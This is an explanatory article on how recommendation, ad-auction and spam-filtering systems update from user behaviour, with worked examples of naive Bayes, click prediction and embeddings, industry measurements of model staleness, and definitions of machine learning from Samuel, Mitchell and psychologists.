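# Do recommendation, advertising and spam-filtering systems learn in a way that matters for general intelligence?

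## What are these systems, and what is in dispute?

Recommendation systems rank items such as videos on a website, advertising systems select which advertisements to show, and spam filters keep unwanted messages out of an inbox. All three were early commercial successes of machine learning, in which programs derive their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Their output changes as people click, buy, watch or complain. Researchers disagree about what to call this change and whether it has anything to do with general intelligence, meaning the ability to reach goals or acquire skills across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

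### Three systems in one day

In the prologue to *The Master Algorithm*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos describes a reader's encounters with machine learning over a whole day, from the clock radio in the morning to the medicine taken before bed. This section describes a shorter day.

Gmail's spam filter scores each incoming message and diverts some to the spam folder. Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* lists some of the information Google's filters use: the network address of the sending machine, the sender's domain, whether a bulk sender has proved its identity, and what users did with earlier mail. Users can press "report spam" when junk reaches the inbox, or "not spam" when a real message lands in the spam folder. According to VentureBeat's *Gmail is now blocking 100 million more spam emails a day*, both responses go back into the filter's training and help it reflect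 individual preferences as well as catch junk in general.

At lunch the same person opens YouTube. The home page comes from a recommender, a system that chooses and orders items, such as videos or products, for a particular user. YouTube's help page lists the main inputs: videos watched, searches, subscriptions, likes and dislikes, videos marked "Not interested", and answers to satisfaction surveys. The system compares these habits with those of similar viewers. If people who like the same tennis videos also tend to watch jazz, a tennis fan may get jazz on the home page without ever having played any. The system can only suggest videos, and the viewer decides what to watch. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), a paper on the past and future of the field, describes an implicit contract in which the system ranks and the user judges.

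Feedback is harder to interpret for a video feed than for a spam filter, because a click does not show that the viewer was glad to have clicked. A YouTube post on the history of its system gives the example of a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like Wimbledon footage and gets a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The company recognised the problem in 2011 and added watch time to the system in 2012, and views then fell by 20%. Later it added surveys in which viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and trained a second model to predict the ratings that other viewers would have given. Cristianini (2019), in *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence*, calls such measures proxies, meaning easily collected, observable stand-ins for something that nobody can observe directly, in this case satisfaction. People at YouTube, rather than the system itself, noticed that clicks were a poor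 proxy and changed what the system counted as success.

Instagram chooses which ads to show by auction. According to Instagram, advertisers first choose an audience, and the system then gives each eligible ad a total value score based on the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, and the quality of the ad. The highest bidder does not always win. Suppose one advertiser offers $10 for a sale and the model puts the chance of a sale at 1 in 1,000, while another offers $4 and the chance is 1 in 200. On average, the first ad is worth one cent each time it appears and the second is worth two. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimated chance. When the desired action is a click, engineers call this task click prediction, which means estimating the probability that a given user will click a given item or ad.

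| System | What it receives | What it can do | What feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | A message, data about its sender, and users' past treatment of similar mail | Deliver the message or divert it to the spam folder | "Report spam" and "not spam" |
| Video feed | A viewer's watch and search history, subscriptions and likes, and the habits of similar viewers | Choose and order the videos on offer | Clicks, watch time, likes, dislikes, "Not interested", survey ratings |
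| Ad auction | Bids, advertisers' chosen audiences, and data on the user's activity | Pick the ad that fills a slot | Views, clicks, purchases, ads that users hide |

Each of these exchanges is trivial, but there are a great many of them. Meta (2026), which owns Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, reported that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used its services in September 2026, and that its third-quarter revenue was $64.6 billion. Almost all of that revenue came from advertising, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, which is about 14 billion a day.

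If this kind of learning were a step towards general intelligence, a large part of humanity would already be supplying the training data. AdExchanger's *Meta Bets That Its Ad Machine Can Fund Its AI Dreams* (2026) reported that Meta also uses the computing infrastructure it is building for what it calls "personal superintelligence" to train the models that select ads. Sharing hardware doesn't mean that the two kinds of system learn in the same way, but it is one reason people ask how different they are.

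### Models, training and generality

A model here is a mathematical formula that turns an input into an output, such as an email into the probability that it is spam. Its parameters are the stored numbers that determine the output. Suppose a toy spam filter has three parameters, each the number of points it gives to a word. "Prize" adds 2 points to a message's score, "urgent" adds 1, and "minutes" subtracts 2. Any message that scores 2 or more goes to the spam folder. "Urgent: claim your prize" scores 3 and goes to spam, while "Urgent: minutes of Monday's meeting" scores minus 1 and gets through. Real models have far more parameters and combine them in more complicated ways.

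Training sets the model's parameters. A training program runs the model on examples, compares its output with what actually happened, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. If people at a school keep moving messages about prize-giving day out of the spam folder, training will lower the parameter for "prize". The size and frequency of these adjustments vary a good deal between systems. Deployment means using the trained model to serve real users.

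Training and deployment can be quite separate. A chatbot's developer typically trains a model, releases it, and leaves its parameters unchanged while people use it. To improve the model, the developer later gathers feedback and trains it further, a stage the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as post-deployment monitoring and updates. In advertising and recommendation, training and deployment are much more closely linked, because users' responses to yesterday's ads and videos become training data for the model that picks the next ones.

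Two kinds of training matter for the dispute. In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer, such as whether a message was spam or whether a user clicked. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. For example, a chess program that gets a point for winning and nothing for losing has to improve without being told which move lost it the game. Engineers can train a video feed either way. Predicting whether a viewer will finish a particular video is a supervised task, while choosing a series of videos that will keep the viewer satisfied over a month suits reinforcement learning better.

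A large language model is trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The first stage resembles supervised learning, with the next word of an existing text as the right answer. The further training often includes reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's preferences or on answers a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematical problem. These models are part of the dispute because they are the most familiar example of general-purpose AI, which the report just mentioned defines as AI that can perform a variety of tasks and is not specialised for one function or domain.

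The opposite of a general-purpose system is a narrow one, built for a single kind of task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* classes self-driving cars as narrow, and by the same standard so are spam filters, video feeds and ad auctions. A spam filter can become extremely good at its job without being able to recommend a film. Being general-purpose is also a weaker property than general intelligence as defined above, because a system might handle many familiar tasks and still be poor at learning new ones.

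A system is usually called narrow because of the limited range of tasks it can do. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) instead calls a system narrow if a human has to change its behaviour from outside whenever its circumstances require a change. On this definition most large language models are narrow, since people must re-prompt or retrain them when conditions shift. A feed that picks up a new musical fashion from viewers' clicks, with no engineer involved, looks less narrow, at least for that one sort of change. But people had to step in when the feed needed to stop relying on clicks, so it also counts as narrow. The usual definition better fits a question about general intelligence, but this one helps to explain why anyone looks to an ad system for lessons about learning.

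The categories are also starting to mix. Meta has tried using large language models on Instagram to better understand users' preferences, and TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reported that an early pilot raised one measure of advertising success by 1%. The system as a whole still does one job, even though the language model in it could be used for many others.

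### Two questions, not one

Arguments about these systems tend to conflate the question of whether they learn at all with the question of whether their kind of learning could lead to general intelligence or is part of it.

People understandably confuse whether these systems learn with whether they learn in a way that matters for general intelligence. A person learns to cook with much the same memory and judgement that they would use to learn to drive, so evidence that someone can learn one thing is fair evidence that they can learn others. The same inference is not safe for machines. A system that does not learn cannot have the right kind of learning, but showing that a system learns does not settle whether its learning is of that kind.

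In 2005 the computer scientist Michael Pazzani complained that Amazon had recommended an 8-inch lid to him because he had bought a 10-inch pan. Nobody at Amazon needed to write a rule that people who buy pans want lids. The system could find that connection in purchase records, and it would have suggested something else if customers had behaved differently. In an everyday sense it had learned something true, but it did not account for the need for a lid to fit the pan, a mistake that a child who had never shopped online would have spotted.

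The example is more than twenty years old, and a present-day shop may well match the sizes, but that would not change the lesson much. A programmer could add a rule that compares diameters, or the system could learn the pattern from a larger set of purchases. Either fix would make the lid fit, but it would not help with the next problem of the same type, such as a phone case for the wrong phone, unless the system had learned the more general idea that some products have to fit others. The fact that these systems respond to purchase data bears only on the first question, and whether they can learn such general ideas from the data they get is part of the second.

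### The main answers

Perhaps the most common view is that the learning is real but limited. Domingos points out that no one programmed a customer's tastes into Amazon's recommender, which learned them by generalising from past purchases. But he also holds that each existing learning algorithm is good for some things but not others. Pazzani was harsher, comparing the recommenders of his day to "idiot savants" that relied on a few very narrow algorithms.

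Others say that "learning" is the wrong word for what is only statistical adjustment. "Machines don't learn", wrote the engineer Andriy Burkov in the preface to *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book*. On his account, a so-called learning machine finds a formula that produces the desired outputs from its training data, and the formula keeps working on new inputs only if they come from the same or a similar statistical distribution.

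The opposite view is that these systems are the clearest case of machines learning from experience. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, describe the software through which people get their news, entertainment or shopping as having goals, making decisions autonomously and learning from experience. *The Shortcut*, a later book by Cristianini, calls recommenders the first intelligent agents that people deal with daily, and in a chapter summary Cristianini says they represent AI agents better than theorem-proving programs do.

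These answers conflict less than they seem to. Cristianini, who gives recommenders much credit as agents, also wrote in 2019 that product recommendation and spam filtering succeeded by exploiting statistical correlations, without the computer needing to understand the text or images it handled. The two opinions are consistent if learning means behaviour that improves with experience, whatever the mechanism. Burkov's objection holds only if learning requires more than that.

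## How does user behaviour change them?

Whether "learning" is the right word depends partly on what happens inside these systems after someone reports a message, clicks an ad or skips a song. In the simplest case, a count goes up by one. In other cases, a formula adjusts the model's parameters, or the parameters stay the same and the person's latest actions are added to the next input. Users cannot tell these cases apart because they see only that the system's behaviour has changed.

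### Counting words in a spam filter

Naive Bayes, the classic method for spam filters that learn, needs little more than counting. The filter stores how many spam messages and how many good messages contain each word, using mail that people have already sorted.

Suppose that "prize" appears in 40 of 100 spam messages and in 1 of 100 good ones. Suppose also that a new message is as likely to be spam as not before the filter looks at its words, which statisticians call even prior odds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that a message containing "prize" is spam:

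0.40 / (0.40 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98

Now the user finds nine more good messages containing "prize" in the spam folder and rescues them. The filter has 109 good messages on record, and 10 of them contain the word, a share of about 0.092. The same formula gives a lower answer:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.092) ≈ 0.81

A real message has many words, and the filter combines their evidence by multiplying odds. Suppose "meeting" appears in 2 of 100 spam messages and 20 of 100 good ones. Before the rescue, "prize" multiplies the odds of spam by 40 and "meeting" divides them by 10, so a message with both words has odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. After the rescue, the probability is about 0.32 (if none of the nine messages contained "meeting"), so the message probably reaches the inbox instead of the spam folder. The method is called "naive" because it multiplies the odds as if words occurred independently.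 "Prize" and "winner" often appear together, so the filter counts much the same evidence twice.

Each correction has less effect the more mail the filter has already counted. If it had started with 10,000 good messages, 100 of them containing "prize", the same nine rescues would have lowered the probability only from 0.976 to 0.973. One person's corrections would therefore hardly change a filter shared by millions of people unless it kept separate counts for that person.

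### Correcting a click prediction

Logistic regression avoids some of the double counting by adjusting all the weights together to reduce the model's errors. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described how Google used it to estimate the chance that someone would click an ad next to search results.

The model has a weight, w, for each feature of the situation, such as a word in the search or in the ad. The value x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The model adds up the weights of the features that are present and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

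p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

The system then shows the ad and records the result, y, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Each weight changes according to this rule:

w ← w + η(y − p)x

The difference y − p is the prediction error, and η (the Greek letter eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In a model with a single feature, where w = −2, x = 1 and η = 0.5, the predicted chance of a click is about 0.12. If the user clicks, the error is 0.88, the weight rises by 0.44 to −1.56, and the next prediction is about 0.17.

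If the user hadn't clicked, the weight would have fallen by only 0.06 and the prediction to about 0.11. A click moves the weight further because the model gave it a low probability. When people click 12% of the time, the occasional large rises and frequent small falls roughly cancel out, and the weight stays near −2. If they start to click more often, the weight climbs until the rises and falls balance again. The prediction therefore drifts towards the real click rate, even though nobody enters that rate into the system.

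Where x is 0, the weight does not change. Google's model had billions of weights, but a typical example involved only hundreds of features, so each click changed only a small fraction of the weights. The system trained on each example once, as it arrived. It always predicted the outcome first, so each click could be used to test the model and then to train it.

A single learning rate for every weight works badly, and McMahan and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment about ten coins. If someone has flipped one coin thousands of times, another flip should hardly change the estimate of how often it lands heads. A coin that nobody has flipped much deserves a bigger adjustment. Google's engineers therefore gave each weight its own rate, which shrinks as errors on that feature accumulate:

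η = α / (β + √(sum of squared past errors))

Here α and β are constants that the engineers choose. Using separate rates instead of a shared one cut one measure of error by 11.2%, in a setting where McMahan and colleagues considered 1% a large improvement. They were comparing ways to set how much the model changes after each click, and did not test how much accuracy it would lose if it stopped updating.

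### Comparing users and films

Most users of a video site have never seen most of its videos, so the site also lacks data on whether they would like them. Collaborative filtering fills these gaps by assuming that people who agreed in the past will agree again. In the table below, 1 means that a person liked a film and 0 means that they didn't.

| | *Alien* | *Blade Runner* | *Notting Hill* |
|---|---|---|---|
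| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | ? | ? | ? |

A recommender can represent each user and each film by an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Suppose Ana's embedding is (1, 0) and Carl's is (0, 1), while *Alien* has (1, 0), *Blade Runner* (0.9, 0.1) and *Notting Hill* (0, 1). To predict whether Ana will like *Blade Runner*, the system multiplies the matching numbers in their two embeddings and adds the results, which gives 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, close to the 1 in the table.

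Training starts with random values for these numbers and corrects them, by a rule much like the one for clicks, until the predictions roughly match the known entries. *Alien* and *Blade Runner* end up with similar embeddings because the same people like them. The first number comes to track something like a taste for science fiction, but the system has no label for that. It identifies each film only by an item ID, which carries no information about the film's content.

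Ben has just joined, and his embedding of (0.5, 0.5) predicts 0.5 for all three films. He watches *Alien* and likes it. The error is 0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.5 his embedding becomes (0.75, 0.5). The prediction for *Blade Runner* rises to about 0.73, although he has never seen it, and the prediction for *Notting Hill* stays at 0.5. In most versions of the method, the embedding of *Alien* also moves slightly towards Ben's, so his reaction slightly affects what Ana and Carl see.

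New ratings don't automatically make such a system better. *Mutable Low-Rank Sketches for Retrain-Free Recommendation* (2026) reports a test of several methods on a dataset of video ratings. The methods first trained on 60% of the training ratings and then received the rest in 30 batches. The average prediction error of FunkSVD, which learns user and item embeddings much as in the example, fell from 0.827 to 0.809. eALS recalculated the affected users' embeddings after every batch, but its error started and ended at 0.828.

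In most large systems today, embeddings are the first layer of a neural network, a model that passes numbers through successive layers of weighted sums. Training adjusts the embeddings and the network's weights together. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) describes Google ad models with hundreds of embedding tables each. The largest tables have 300 million rows, and embeddings account for most of the parameters.

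### Three changes that look alike

Suppose that someone skips three slow songs on a music service and the next few are livelier. There are at least three possible explanations.

One is a parameter update. The skips became training examples, and a rule like the ones above changed the model's stored numbers. Engineers call this online learning when it happens continuously as data arrive, instead of through occasional retraining from scratch. The change would remain even if the service deleted the listener's history, and it could affect other listeners too.

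Alternatively, the parameters may have stayed fixed and only the input changed. For example, a model might score lively songs with the formula 1 + 2 × (number of slow songs just skipped). The score is 1 before any skips and 7 after three, but the parameters, 1 and 2, do not change. If the service deleted the record of the skips, the score would return to 1.

Finally, engineers might have rebuilt the model that day. They might have given it a new goal, a new kind of input or a new design, or trained a replacement from scratch on recent data. YouTube, for example, changed its recommender's goal from clicks to watch time.

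| Change | What is different afterwards | If the service deletes the user's history | Whose recommendations change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter update | The model's stored numbers | The change remains | Potentially everyone's |
| New input | The list of recent actions given to the model | The change disappears | That user's |
| Rebuild | The model's goal, inputs or design, or its whole set of parameters | The change remains | Everyone's |

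### What changes during a session

The personalisation that people notice within a session comes mainly from new input to a model whose parameters stay fixed. The clearest evidence comes from Pinterest, a site where people save images. *TransAct* (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023) reported that the company retrained the model behind its home page from scratch twice a week. Between retrainings, the page still responded to what a user did, although the parameters stayed the same.

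It could do so because the model received the user's last 100 actions with every request. The list included the time of each action, its type (such as a save, a click or a hide) and an embedding of the pin's content. A transformer, the type of neural network also used in large language models, combined this list with information about each candidate pin to predict what the user would do with that pin.

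Xia and colleagues ran an A/B test of the design, randomly assigning 1.5% of the home page's visitors to each version. Visitors whose recent actions entered the model saved 11% more pins and hid 10% fewer than the others. Among people who had saved nothing in the previous 28 days, saves rose by 17%, which makes sense if the model had little other information about them. In a separate test on stored data, removing the recent actions reduced accuracy in predicting saves by 8.6%, while removing a daily summary of each user's longer-term behaviour reduced it by 2.5%.

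The fixed parameters still determined how the model responded to a given list of actions. The new model's advantage shrank over two weeks when Pinterest did not retrain it, and regular retraining on fresh data prevented much of the loss. Even a model that receives up-to-the-minute input can go out of date, because the relationship between a series of actions and the next one also changes.

Relying on recent actions narrowed the range of topics on people's home pages by 2% to 3%, because the model concentrated on whatever had just caught their attention. Pinterest countered this by hiding the most recent actions from the model during training, going back a random length of time up to 24 hours. The company's later *TransAct V2* (2025) added much longer user histories to the input.

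Spam filters fit this pattern less well, since a message's sender and wording usually matter more than the recipient's most recent actions. A few recommenders update their parameters so often that both kinds of change can occur in a single session.

### How quickly a model goes stale

Several companies have measured how much worse their systems perform when the parameters stop changing. Engineers at Facebook trained a model on one day's data and tested it on each of the next six days, and its accuracy declined as the gap grew. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) estimated that training daily instead of weekly would reduce prediction error by about 1%. It also reported that combining two types of model reduced error by at least 3%, and that information about the past behaviour of users and ads mattered most.

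Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, found a much faster decline in 2020. *Kraken*, by Xie, Ren and colleagues, describes a live test of two versions of a recommendation model, one updated every five minutes and the other frozen at the start. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen item that the user responded to higher than one that the user ignored. Guessing gives 50%. The frozen model's AUC fell by 4.7% within an hour, while the updated model's held steady.

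ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, published the most detailed comparison. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) first simulated updates on a public dataset of seven days of ad clicks. They trained a model on the first five days, then fed it the last two in chronological slices. Before each slice, they copied the latest parameters to the model that made the predictions. They varied the length of the slices and compared the results with those of a model that stopped training after day five.

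| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

More frequent updates gave better predictions, but most of the benefit came from updating at all. Cutting the interval from five hours to 30 minutes added only 0.14 percentage points. In a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, however, online training beat conventional batch training by 14% to 18% every day. Liu and colleagues don't say how often the batch-trained model received new data, so it is hard to know how much of the gap came from updating within minutes rather than days.

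The results probably differ so much because a model goes stale faster when its material changes faster. A short-video app receives a constant stream of new clips, and a frozen model has no useful embeddings for any of them, while ad campaigns tend to last longer. The companies were also describing systems they had built and wanted to justify, although Facebook reported only modest gains.

Monolith's design gives a better idea of what goes out of date. ByteDance sent new embeddings for users and items to the live system every minute or so, but updated the rest of the neural network only once a day. Liu and colleagues say the daily updates caused no obvious loss, because the network's shared weights change much more slowly than the embeddings. Roughly, the fast updates record facts about particular users and videos, such as who has started watching what, and the slower ones adjust the general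 rules for turning those facts into predictions.

Losing a little of this information did hardly any harm. Liu and colleagues calculated that if ByteDance spread a model over 1,000 machines and saved copies only once a day, a machine failure every ten days would erase a day's feedback from about 15,000 of 15 million users. They considered that acceptable. Fresh data clearly help such a system in bulk, but most individual clicks make no noticeable difference.

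### How current systems update

The experiments at Facebook, Kuaishou and ByteDance are now several years old, and frequent updating has become routine at large companies, although the methods vary. By 2022, Google's ad system had replaced the logistic regression it used in 2013 with a neural network that had billions of weights and trained on more than 100 billion examples. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the network still went through the examples once, in chronological order, and continued as new ones arrived. The paper gives the example of a search for "yarn for sale", where one shop's ad might have a 15.3% chance of a click and another's 10.4%. Unlike a translation, such figures can't stay correct permanently, because people's interests and the competing ads keep changing.

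Kurian and colleagues describe the same approach in two phases. A new Google model first trains on many months of past events in a couple of days, typically using 64 to 256 specialised chips. Once it has caught up, it trains only on new events, in cycles that might last an hour, and needs one to four chips. Keeping a model up to date therefore takes much less computing power than building one.

Some systems update faster. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes the new recommender at Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service. The live model receives new parameters every ten minutes. Half of all listening events affect it within 45 minutes, and nearly all within an hour. The model also takes the listener's history as input at each request, so a skipped song can influence later choices well before it affects the parameters. Both kinds of change may occur in one sitting if the listener plays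 music for an hour or more. *Gryphon-v2* (2026), a recommender with a similar design, also updates every ten minutes. *TAGR* (2026) describes Kuaishou's ad system for live streams, which trains continually on small batches of new data and copies the results to the live service from time to time.

Other companies still retrain their models in rounds. Amap, a Chinese navigation app, logs users' responses, builds the next training set from them and then releases an updated model, according to *IntHQ* (2026). Each prediction uses the user's 100 most recent interactions, so the app can adapt to a person between rounds.

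Training on the latest data can also make a model worse. *Trinity* (2026) found that this happened on some days with users new to a service, because their behaviour was so erratic. After each round of training, the system adopts the new model only if it ranks items more accurately than the one in use and its predicted click rates stay close to the real ones. Otherwise the old model stays in use, and that day's behaviour does not change its parameters.

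The size of the models limits how fast they can change. Companies usually train a model on one group of machines and serve users from another, so they have to copy updates between them. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that more than 10% of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. They calculate that copying a tenth of the parameters of a 200-terabyte model over a standard data-centre network would take more than 26 minutes, so the copy would be out of date when it arrived. They propose training small corrections directly on the machines that serve users, with a full update every hour to stop errors from building up. In their tests, this improved accuracy by between 0.04% and 0.24% over existing ways of sending partial updates.

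Because of such delays, retraining a model on a fixed schedule can work better than waiting for signs of trouble. *When to Retrain* (2026) compared policies for deciding when to rebuild a model whose data keep shifting, and found that a fixed schedule was more reliable when retraining took a long time to complete. The ranking of the policies also changed completely depending on whether the model made small updates after each example between retrainings.

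### Who redesigns the model

Ordinary training cannot change what it is training for. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, set this out mathematically for YouTube. In slightly simplified notation, training finds the best parameters, θ, for a given design, Φ:

θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises L(D; θ, Φ)

Here D is the log of what users did, and L is a measure of error that a training program can calculate. The design, Φ, includes the structure of the model, the method of training and the definition of reward. Choosing a design is a separate problem:

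Φ* = the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ))

M is what the company actually wants, such as users who are still satisfied weeks later. M can't be calculated from the logs, so the only way to find out how a design affects it is to try the design on real users and wait. A model can get better at minimising L while M gets worse, as happened when YouTube rewarded clicks.

Until recently, human engineers did nearly all of this redesigning. Wang and colleagues have handed part of it to agents built on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. One agent runs every five minutes to propose changes to the recommendation model's code, train candidates and score them on recent data. Another reviews the candidates once a day and picks some for live experiments. The agents can also search the logs for patterns. In one case they generated the hypothesis that videos people share also hold viewers for longer.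 Such a finding can lead to a new definition of reward. YouTube has added several of the resulting changes to its live system.

*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a similar effort on a larger scale. Its agents completed 636 experiments that changed recommendation models in about 25 days, and 560 of the altered models scored better than the existing ones on stored data. Far fewer went on to live tests, and a better score on stored data does not guarantee happier users.

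With agents of this kind, user behaviour can lead to a new design even if no engineer has noticed the pattern. However, separate language models write the new code, and the recommender's own training still adjusts only its parameters. At YouTube, people also choose the metrics the agents try to improve and limit how much other metrics may worsen.

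## Does that change count as learning?

The answer depends on the definition of learning. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a review that lists more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. The main disagreements are over whether a learner has to improve, whether it has to handle new cases, and whether it has to understand anything. The word-counting spam filter described above is a good test case because its memory consists only of word counts, which anyone can inspect.

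### Learning by rote and by generalising

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described an IBM computer that got better at checkers (draughts) by playing it. Samuel wanted to make a machine behave in a way that people would call learning if a human or an animal did it. Kodelja (2019) points out in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?* that the article doesn't contain the definition textbooks often credit to Samuel, in which machine learning gives computers the ability to learn "without being explicitly programmed".

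The spam filter learns by Samuel's standard. Most people would say that an office assistant who stopped binning messages about prize-giving day after the boss had rescued nine of them had learned. The filter's behaviour changes in the same way after the same corrections. But this standard concerns only outward behaviour, and Samuel's own program could improve in two very different ways.

One method was rote learning. The program chose its moves by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions it might reach. It also saved positions from its games with their scores. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a saved position whose score came from a search three moves deep, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. Its memory grew to about 53,000 positions. The program came to play very good openings and could recognise most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game hardly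 improved, presumably because middle-game positions vary so much that few recur. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to play the middle game significantly better.

The other way was to save only generalisations. This version scored a position by adding up 16 weighted features of the board, which it chose from Samuel's list of 38. As it played, it compared its score for an earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. Its strengths were almost the reverse of the rote learner's. According to the passages Kodelja quotes, its openings tended to be weak, but it soon played a good middle game.

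A spam filter could also work by rote, keeping a copy of every message users had reported and blocking exact duplicates. A spammer could get past it by changing one word. The word-counting filter can classify messages it hasn't seen before because it combines what it has stored about the separate words, much as Samuel's second program combined features of the board. It therefore generalises in Samuel's sense.

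Samuel did not think a program of this kind was a step towards general intelligence. His article contrasts two approaches to machine learning. The first, training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks engineers could build in 1959 were far smaller than those of animals. The second, writing a highly organised program to learn only certain things, was practical immediately, but someone would have to reprogram the machine for each new use. Samuel chose the second approach, and the word-counting filter takes the same one.

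### Improvement with experience

Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) contains the definition of learning that computer scientists quote most often. A program learns if its performance on a class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. The spam filter's task is sorting incoming mail, and its experience is the mail that users have reported or rescued. Its performance might be measured by the share of messages it sorts correctly. If that share rises as the corrections accumulate, the filter is learning.

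Someone has to choose P, and that choice determines what the system learns to do. Samuel's program could work out the weights of most features for itself, but Samuel had to specify that having more pieces than the opponent was good. With the sign reversed, the program would have become better and better at losing its pieces. In the same way, a spam filter would learn to deliver junk if its owner reported every good message as spam and marked every piece of junk as not spam.

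A system can also improve at one task while getting worse at a closely related one. Scott (1983), in *Learning*, mentions that Samuel's program played worse against strong opponents after learning from weak ones, although it was certainly learning to beat the weak ones. Scott used this example against Herbert Simon's earlier definition of learning as any change that lets a system do better the next time it faces the same or a similar task. Mitchell's definition handles such cases better because it requires the tasks and the performance measure to be specified.

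Another of Scott's objections to Simon was that people shave better with a new razor blade, yet nobody would call changing the blade learning. Mitchell's definition avoids this problem too, because it requires the improvement to come from experience. By the same reasoning, a recommender isn't learning when engineers rebuild it, as YouTube's engineers did when they added watch time to its system.

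### The click counter

The definition is still very broad. Suppose an online shop sells three mugs and shows each of them to 1,000 visitors. The first mug gets 100 clicks, the second 50 and the third 20. A program adds up the clicks and from then on puts the mug with the most clicks at the top of the page. Without any data, it would have had to pick the top mug at random, and about 5.7% of visitors would have clicked on it. Now about 10% do. The program only adds and sorts, but its performance has improved with experience, so it has learned by Mitchell's definition.

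Computer scientists have long known that such definitions count what some very simple programs do as learning. Riddle (1999), in university notes on machine learning, gives the example of a database that answers queries better after users update its entries, and describes such cases as rote learning or caching (storing answers for reuse). *Models of Learning Systems* (1978) places systems on a spectrum according to what they alter. Databases, at one end, alter stored statements, adaptive control systems alter parameters, and concept-forming systems alter structures. The click counter is close to the database end. The model Google used in 2013 to predict ad clicks belongs in the middle, because each click adjusted its weights. The spam filter is harder to place, because its counts are simple records but also work as parameters when it scores a message.

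Perhaps a system must also succeed on unseen cases to count as learning. This would explain why a filter that blocks only exact copies of earlier spam seems unimpressive. Engineers also normally judge their models, including the one Google used for ads, on unseen cases.

However, the condition doesn't exclude the click counter. Each new visitor is an unseen case, and the counter correctly predicts that this person is more likely to click on the first mug than on the third. But it can't deal with a new mug. If the shop adds one that differs from the bestseller only in the colour of its handle, the counter starts it at zero clicks and puts it at the bottom of the page. A program that recorded clicks by shape, size and price would do better.

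The spam filter has a similar limit. It can classify a new message as long as some of the words appeared in the mail it has already counted. If spammers switch from "prize" to "jackpot", and the filter has never counted "jackpot", it can't use the new word as evidence, even though a human reader would easily see the connection. Whether a case counts as unseen therefore depends on how the system describes its cases. The counter generalises to new visitors and the filter to new combinations of familiar words, but neither generalises to things that merely have a similar meaning.

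It seems reasonable to say that the counter learns, but very little. To deny that it learns at all, we would have to set a minimum amount of generalisation, and any minimum would be arbitrary. It is more useful to ask how far a system's learning carries over to new cases than whether it learns, because the answer varies greatly between systems that all meet Mitchell's definition.

### What psychologists mean by learning

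Psychologists have had to define learning for animals that can't report what they know. *What is learning?* (De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors, 2013) defines it as a change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment. A regularity involves more than one stimulus or more than one moment. Someone who stops jumping at a loud bang after hearing it twenty times has learned, because the repetition changed their behaviour. Jumping at the first bang isn't learning, because it is a response to one stimulus at one moment. Two stimuli that occur together also form a regularity, even if they do so only once.

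For the spam filter, the regularity is that "prize" tends to appear in messages that users report. De Houwer and colleagues explain how to check that a regularity caused a change in behaviour. If a dog begins to salivate at a light that has always come just before food, the experimenter can give another dog the same amount of light and food without pairing them. The equivalent test for a filter is to shuffle the labels. In the earlier example, "prize" appeared in 40 of 100 spam messages and 1 of 100 good ones. If someone assigned the same 200 labels at random, each group would contain about 20 messages with the word. "Prize" would then no longer count as evidence either way, which shows that the filter treats the word as suspicious only because of the pattern in the reports.

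This definition applied only to organisms. Burgos (2018), in *Is a Nervous System Necessary for Learning?*, found that definitions based on behaviour tend to have this limit and so exclude machines. In *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups*, De Houwer and Hughes later extended the definition to genes, machines and groups. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer stressed that a system has learned only if regularities have changed how it responds to a stimulus, so a change in behaviour is not enough by itself.

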